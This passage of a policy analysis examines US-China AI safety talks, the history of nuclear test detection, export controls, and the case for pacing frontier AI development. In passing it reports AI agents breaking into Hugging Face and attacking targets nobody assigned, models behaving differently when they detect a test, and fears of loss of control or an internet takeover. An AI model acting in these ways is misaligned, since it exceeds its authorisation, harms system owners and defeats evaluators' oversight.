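China may have shifted more. MacCarthy thought its officials were ready to move beyond their older focus on content and take cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control seriously. His evidence included a recent report in which a committee affiliated with the internet regulator used Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments. This suggests foreign safety research has influenced Chinese thinking, but he did not trace the change to a particular test.

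Former officials have offered little support for the idea that test results change negotiating positions. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, valued the talks mainly because they would give Washington "visibility" into China's progress. In her account, the talks provide information to analysts rather than being shaped by test results. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for AI, partly because the necessary data did not exist.

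Bessent may have seen NSA results in classified briefings, and they may have made him firmer on chips. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the missing alert threshold, because China would have to know about a threshold to use it, and at least one government would probably want to announce it.

The Miami summit is a fair test of whether evaluations shape the American position. In September the US government was worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos, and in December UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5. If evaluations matter, this finding should affect what Trump's officials ask for at the summit.

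### The 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests

Technical evidence has shaped talks between rival powers before. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to decide whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Laboratories, led the American experts, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fyodorov led the Soviet ones. The scientists compared several ways to detect explosions, including by sound waves, radioactive debris and ground vibrations.

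Their joint report proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten ships. They concluded that the network could detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, provided inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious underground events. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Negotiations opened on 31 October.

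New measurements then changed the American position. Underground explosions in Nevada that October had produced weaker vibrations than the experts had assumed, so monitors would confuse many more earthquakes with bombs. American negotiators presented the data in January 1959, and Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the agreed conclusions. In February 1960 the Americans proposed to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

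Politics mattered throughout. Public anger over radioactive fallout was pushing both governments towards a ban, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests. But all three degrees of influence are documented. Officials cited the experts' report, their successors wrote a threshold in units both sides could measure, and new data led one government to change its proposal. Better evidence also made agreement harder in this case.

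### Why AI results are harder to share

Outsiders can study a closed AI model only through the access its developer allows. They have no equivalent of the seismometer, which could record a Soviet nuclear test from Sweden without Soviet permission and without revealing how the bomb worked. CAISI can test Chinese models once their weights are public, but Chinese testers have no comparable way to examine a restricted American model such as Mythos, so Beijing would have to rely on Washington's account of the most important results.

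Beijing has reasons to hesitate. American officials have used CAISI's tests to promote American products, and they accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. Before the September talks, a blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier models should apply equally to both countries. Washington also has reasons for doubt, because passing China's published testing standard for chatbots reveals little about how well a model can hack. The two sides could reasonably start by checking each other's work on open-weight models, but this would not cover the leading closed ones.

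American officials classified their cyber benchmark partly to hide what they know about offensive and defensive operations, so they are unlikely to share it with China. Without the benchmark, China cannot tell what an American warning means.

Sharing a result can also reveal a capability. If American officials told their counterparts that a new model could disable a certain type of power-grid controller, they would disclose that the attack is possible and that the United States may be able to carry it out. China could then repair its controllers and look for the same flaw in American ones. Chu argued that dialogue would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities, and even "how to exploit" them, which illustrates why both governments will be careful.

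Some exchanges avoid most of these difficulties. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at Brookings that experts compare ways to test for loss of control, build secure test environments, and deal with models that behave differently when they detect a test. These comparisons do not require a score. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public.

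Asia Society thought chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest subjects for technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to gain such knowledge. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. They have also helped Anthropic develop filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other American developers. The two governments could discuss how such filters work without exchanging the secret questions used to test them.

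The United States and China could begin with an event-based threshold for using the incident channel. Each might promise to call the other within a day of learning that a model developed in its territory has entered a computer system in the other country without permission. Officials could apply this rule without agreeing on a benchmark, but it would give them no warning before the first break-in.

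## Do export controls make safety affordable?

The incident channel would help the United States and China deal with an accident, but it would not slow developers in either country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to slow down for safety and argues that export controls help make this possible by also holding China back. The controls probably give the United States some extra months, but American policy does not require anyone to use them for safety.

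### Amodei's argument, premise by premise

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI development was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September he had changed his mind, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

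He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training would continue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the word more narrowly, as moderating when developers in a country build AI above a specified capability level. A government using this definition would need an evaluation to tell whether a model had reached that level.

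The case for combining pacing with export controls rests on six premises:

1. Extra time would make AI safer. Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risks if they had another year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and spent it on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend).
2. A Chinese lead would be dangerous. Amodei expects Chinese developers to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and thinks China could use AI-driven drones and other systems to dominate democracies militarily.
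3. Democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If they slow by more, China overtakes them.
4. Chips largely determine the size of the lead, and governments can restrict them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, named energy, talent and compute as the critical resources and said that China meaningfully lagged only in compute.
5. A Chinese promise to slow down would be hard to verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls".
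6. American companies would use the time for safety work.

Amodei argues that the United States could use a lead over China to slow down even if China did not. A country with an eight-month lead could spend up to eight months on safety while its rival carried on at full speed. If American developers instead worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead would last 16 months. Export controls could lengthen the lead and so allow more time for safety.

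A government that adopted this pacing policy would have to know how long its lead was. CAISI and UK AISI measured gaps of about four to eight months in 2026, depending on the model and the test. The American chip rules do not use those figures.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This interest is a good reason to check each premise separately, but the argument could still be right.

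### A model of racing and safety

The idea that a leader can put only as much effort into safety as its lead allows has a counterpart in game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Teams that choose more safety move more slowly.

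Suppose there are two teams, and the leader chooses safety level s. The leader is ahead by D, measured in the same units as safety, so the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if the leader does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the follower doesn't mind losing, and if e is 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

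If the follower overtakes, its expected score is at most about s − D. If it stays behind, its expected score is s × (1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ D / e.

When enmity (e) is 1, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead, which is Amodei's rule. When the follower is less hostile, the leader can choose a higher level. For example, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.8.

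Export controls could affect both the lead and enmity. Suppose they raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also made Beijing more hostile, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.7. The safety level the leader could sustain would fall from 0.8 to about 0.71. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a way to measure enmity between governments. But the example shows that someone can accept that the controls lengthen the American lead and still think they make AI less safe.

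In the same model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind the leader has more reason to take risks. Governments that publish capability gaps might therefore encourage racing, but they also need those figures to decide how much time they can spare for safety.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group has estimated how much American policy could change China's supply of compute. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms.

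In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. The United States has seven times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, when the ratio peaks. By 2030 the ratio falls to five, or to three if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress crack down on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 exports. This raises the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. The ratio in 2030 depends mostly on Chinese factories, and is 17 if they expand slowly and 5 if they expand quickly.

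Rhodium thinks neither kind of policy can be coherent unless Washington closes the smuggling routes and the unregulated rental market. It thinks a muddle between the two is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and advisers keep gaining and losing influence in the White House.

### From a compute ratio to months

A compute ratio has to be converted into time before anyone can compare it with Amodei's year or two. Suppose developers in both countries use the same algorithms, which become g times more efficient each year. A developer with only 1/R of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once algorithms have become R times more efficient. That takes t years, where gᵗ = R, so

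t = ln R / ln g.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. With g = 6, Rhodium's ratios are worth these amounts of time:

| Scenario and year | Compute ratio | Time it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 | 13 months |
| Enforcement, 2027 | 12 | 17 months |
| Transactional, 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | 5 | 11 months |
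| Transactional, 2030, fast growth in Chinese chips | 3 | 7 months |
| Enforcement, 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | 17 | 19 months |
| Enforcement, 2030, fast growth in Chinese chips | 5 | 11 months |

In 2027, strict enforcement provides about four months more than the transactional policy. That is useful but modest, given how much diplomatic and commercial conflict enforcement might cause. The gain is small because time grows with the logarithm of the American advantage, so each doubling of that ratio adds 4.6 months, whether from 6 to 12 or from 12 to 24.

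The answer also depends heavily on g. A ratio of 7 would give a lead of 21 months if algorithms became only three times more efficient each year, and ten months if they became ten times more efficient. If AI took over so much research that a sixfold gain needed six months instead of a year, every figure in the table would halve. A compute lead therefore gives the least time when research is moving fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down. This would not hold if Chinese developers lacked the chips to automate their own research, since their progress would then speed up less.

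### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that China's supply of compute stays the same while Chinese developers catch up. If that supply doubled every year, the time to catch up at a ratio of 7 would fall from 13 months to about nine.

It also treats each country as a single developer. Rhodium's ratios compare total national compute, which many companies share and use for many things, whereas a frontier model comes from one company's training run. If the leading American developer had a fifth of American compute and the leading Chinese developer had half of China's, a national ratio of 7 would be a ratio of only 2.8 between the two companies, or a lead of about seven months. The Chinese government could therefore shorten the American lead by gathering the country's chips into one project, without importing any more.

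If American companies kept their best methods secret, their lead would be longer than the formula suggests, because Chinese developers could not use a new American algorithm immediately unless somebody published, leaked or stole it. Secrecy has probably made little difference so far, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), because most advances in one country have quickly reached the other.

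Distillation shortens the lead, but it requires a better model to copy. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers who rely on distillation would slow down somewhat too. Amodei's rule is too strict to the extent that this is true.

Finally, companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. A country with seven times as much compute can run roughly seven times as many copies of an equally capable model. It could use them to look for software flaws, defend networks or do AI research. The formula leaves out this advantage, which remains even after the rival's best model has caught up.

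The measured gaps of four to eight months are shorter than the 12 months the formula gives for a ratio of 6. Distillation, concentrated Chinese compute, smuggled chips or an error in the estimate of g could explain the difference. The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when a Chinese model will match an American one.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

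Chinese executives have said that their companies lack chips. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Executives may exaggerate to get Washington to relax the controls, but they also have a reason not to admit to a shortage, because they need to reassure investors and customers.

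Liang also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, making up that difference takes about five to nine months. This supports the premise that chips affect the size of the lead, though one founder's estimate is a weak basis for an exact figure.

More recently, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the companies' plans, that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source said that new limits on rented computing power could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

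These reports are only partly about export controls. The source attributed part of the delay so far to better safeguards against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had put in place themselves. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, and its effects had only been forecast. If the company safeguards account for much of the delay, the United States could lengthen its lead somewhat without new export rules.

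On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said its new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the chip shortage has not stopped Z.ai from improving its models and may have pushed it to find more efficient methods.

Supporters of export controls say they have already worked. Feith (2026), a former State Department official, told the Senate that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, in significant part because of American and allied controls. In its 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic called the democracies' lead in compute substantial and warned them not to squander it. The evidence for both claims is stronger for chips than for models, because a country can fall behind in chips while its developers keep up by smuggling or renting chips and copying foreign models.

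Smuggling also makes it hard to judge the policy by its results so far. SemiAnalysis estimates that about a million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which would be a large addition to Chinese compute. It also looked for signs of smuggling in trade statistics, where Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many of them contained AI chips.

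So the gaps measured in 2026 show how Chinese developers did under leaky controls, but not how far behind they would be under strict controls or none. The November rule may provide a better test, since suppliers have reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If Chinese releases become less frequent in 2027 and the measured gap grows, the case for the controls will be much stronger.

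### Jensen Huang on self-reliance and leverage

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, two days after Jensen Huang opposed the idea. According to Rhodium, Huang and his allies see recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. They think tighter controls would speed up China's drive to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones.

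Huang's argument challenges the premise that governments can use chips to preserve a lead, and Rhodium's figures allow a rough check. If Chinese chip production grows quickly under either policy, the ratio in 2030 is 5 with strict enforcement and 3 with the transactional policy. But if strict enforcement causes the fast growth, and production would have grown slowly under the transactional policy, the 2030 ratio is 5 in both cases. Washington would then have gained about four months in 2027 and nothing by 2030, and American chipmakers would have lost Chinese sales in the meantime.

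The disagreement is therefore partly about when the dangerous period will come. Amodei worries about 2027, so an advantage in that year matters a lot to him even if it later disappears. Someone who expects AI to develop gradually over decades has more reason to care about who makes China's chips in 2030.

Huang's point about leverage is strongest for rented compute. An American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer in a day, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in Shanghai. Rhodium's ratio counts both as compute available to China, so it somewhat understates American leverage in the transactional scenario.

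But MacCarthy wrote that the Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems, because Washington could exploit the dependence. They prefer domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei, and accept that these will be worse for training for some time. MacCarthy concluded that the controls only help China's push for self-sufficiency. His account also suggests that relaxing the controls won't prevent self-sufficiency if Beijing intends to pursue it anyway. Chinese companies may be less patient than their government, and would probably buy some Nvidia chips if they could. The controls send that money to Huawei instead, which is a drawback, but Rhodium's scenarios don't settle how much it would speed up production.

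### Sacks, Trump and slowing down at home

Other critics object to slowing American developers at all. David Sacks had warned Trump in May that even a voluntary review would slow releases, and Trump reacted similarly to Amodei's essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, writes that Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, adds that European governments also said halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed to halt it.

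A month's delay shortens the lead by at most a month, and by less if research continues while testers examine the finished model. It is therefore too strong to claim that any slowing gives up the lead, which would mean that no export controls, however strict, could allow time for safety work. Sacks's worry makes more sense for an open-ended slowdown, because officials could find it hard to end one once the lead had gone.

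Others think that the United States could slow down without any new action against China. *America First*, an online essay, argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, so the United States might be able to control the pace of AI progress by itself. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that the American advantage in compute carries over to model quality, and that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently. The blog also predicts that China will do best in applying AI, where rules for frontier developers would matter less.

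The test results of late 2026 weaken the more confident version of this view. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading American model from four months earlier on UK AISI's new cyber tests. Four months is enough for a thorough review of a new model, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants. The United States therefore has time for modest precautions now, but would need a longer lead or an agreement with China for a long slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei responds similarly to the objection that China will catch up, saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

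### Is a Chinese lead as dangerous as Amodei assumes?

How much the United States needs to stay ahead depends on what would happen if China led. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. To turn a better model into military equipment such as drones, and to use that equipment, a country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units, so a small lead on a benchmark may change very little. A lead would matter if, for example, China could attack American weapons systems and American defenders could neither detect the attack nor repair the damage.

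Bauschard also found an inconsistency. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. The two fears are compatible, since either outcome is possible. But if loss of control is more likely, an American system built in a hurry may be as dangerous as a Chinese one, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

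A very large American lead might be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues more generally that if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it. The belief that motivates a race therefore also raises the risk of war. These arguments suggest that a moderate lead is safer than an overwhelming one, but they don't show how large a lead would be too large.

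### Whether the controls spoil cooperation

Amodei argued in his September essay that Washington should not sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and should act against smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan reported that Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

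The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a zero-sum belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) will win. A government that thinks its rival believes this has little reason to trust an offer to slow down together. In the racing model, this distrust is the enmity that reduces how much safety a leader can maintain without risking its lead.

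MacCarthy dislikes the controls but did not expect tighter ones to end the safety talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI on the day the remote-access rule took effect, though no one can know whether they would have agreed on more without it.

Agreeing to slow down is much harder than talking about accidents. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" China, and to give it up in exchange for a mutual pacing deal. If export controls count as throttling, then on this view they are useful mainly as a bargaining tool.

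That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to keep the controls in place during negotiations. If Washington will keep its controls whatever Beijing does, Beijing gains no chips by slowing down. A workable deal would probably have to ease some controls in return for limits that outsiders could verify, and the United States would then lose part of the lead the controls had preserved. Verification is still the hardest part, since neither government can inspect the other's closed models.

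### Who would spend the time on safety

If export controls gave the United States an extra four months in 2027, an American company could use that time to test its next model more carefully or to build a stronger one. A company that chose testing would fall behind its American competitors whatever happened in China. For this reason, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, but he acknowledges that some coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.

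In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, and by November it had begun working with them. Puel noted that this was the first time a laboratory had committed to such measures without waiting for others, but called the measures modest.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position will find it hard to give up months of progress, however sincere its chief executive is. Export controls do not address his objection, which is to the premise that companies would use the time well.

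In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The proposal is still an outline. The three chip export bills he supports are further along, as parts of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. But as MacCarthy describes them, none would require an American developer to test a model or delay its release.
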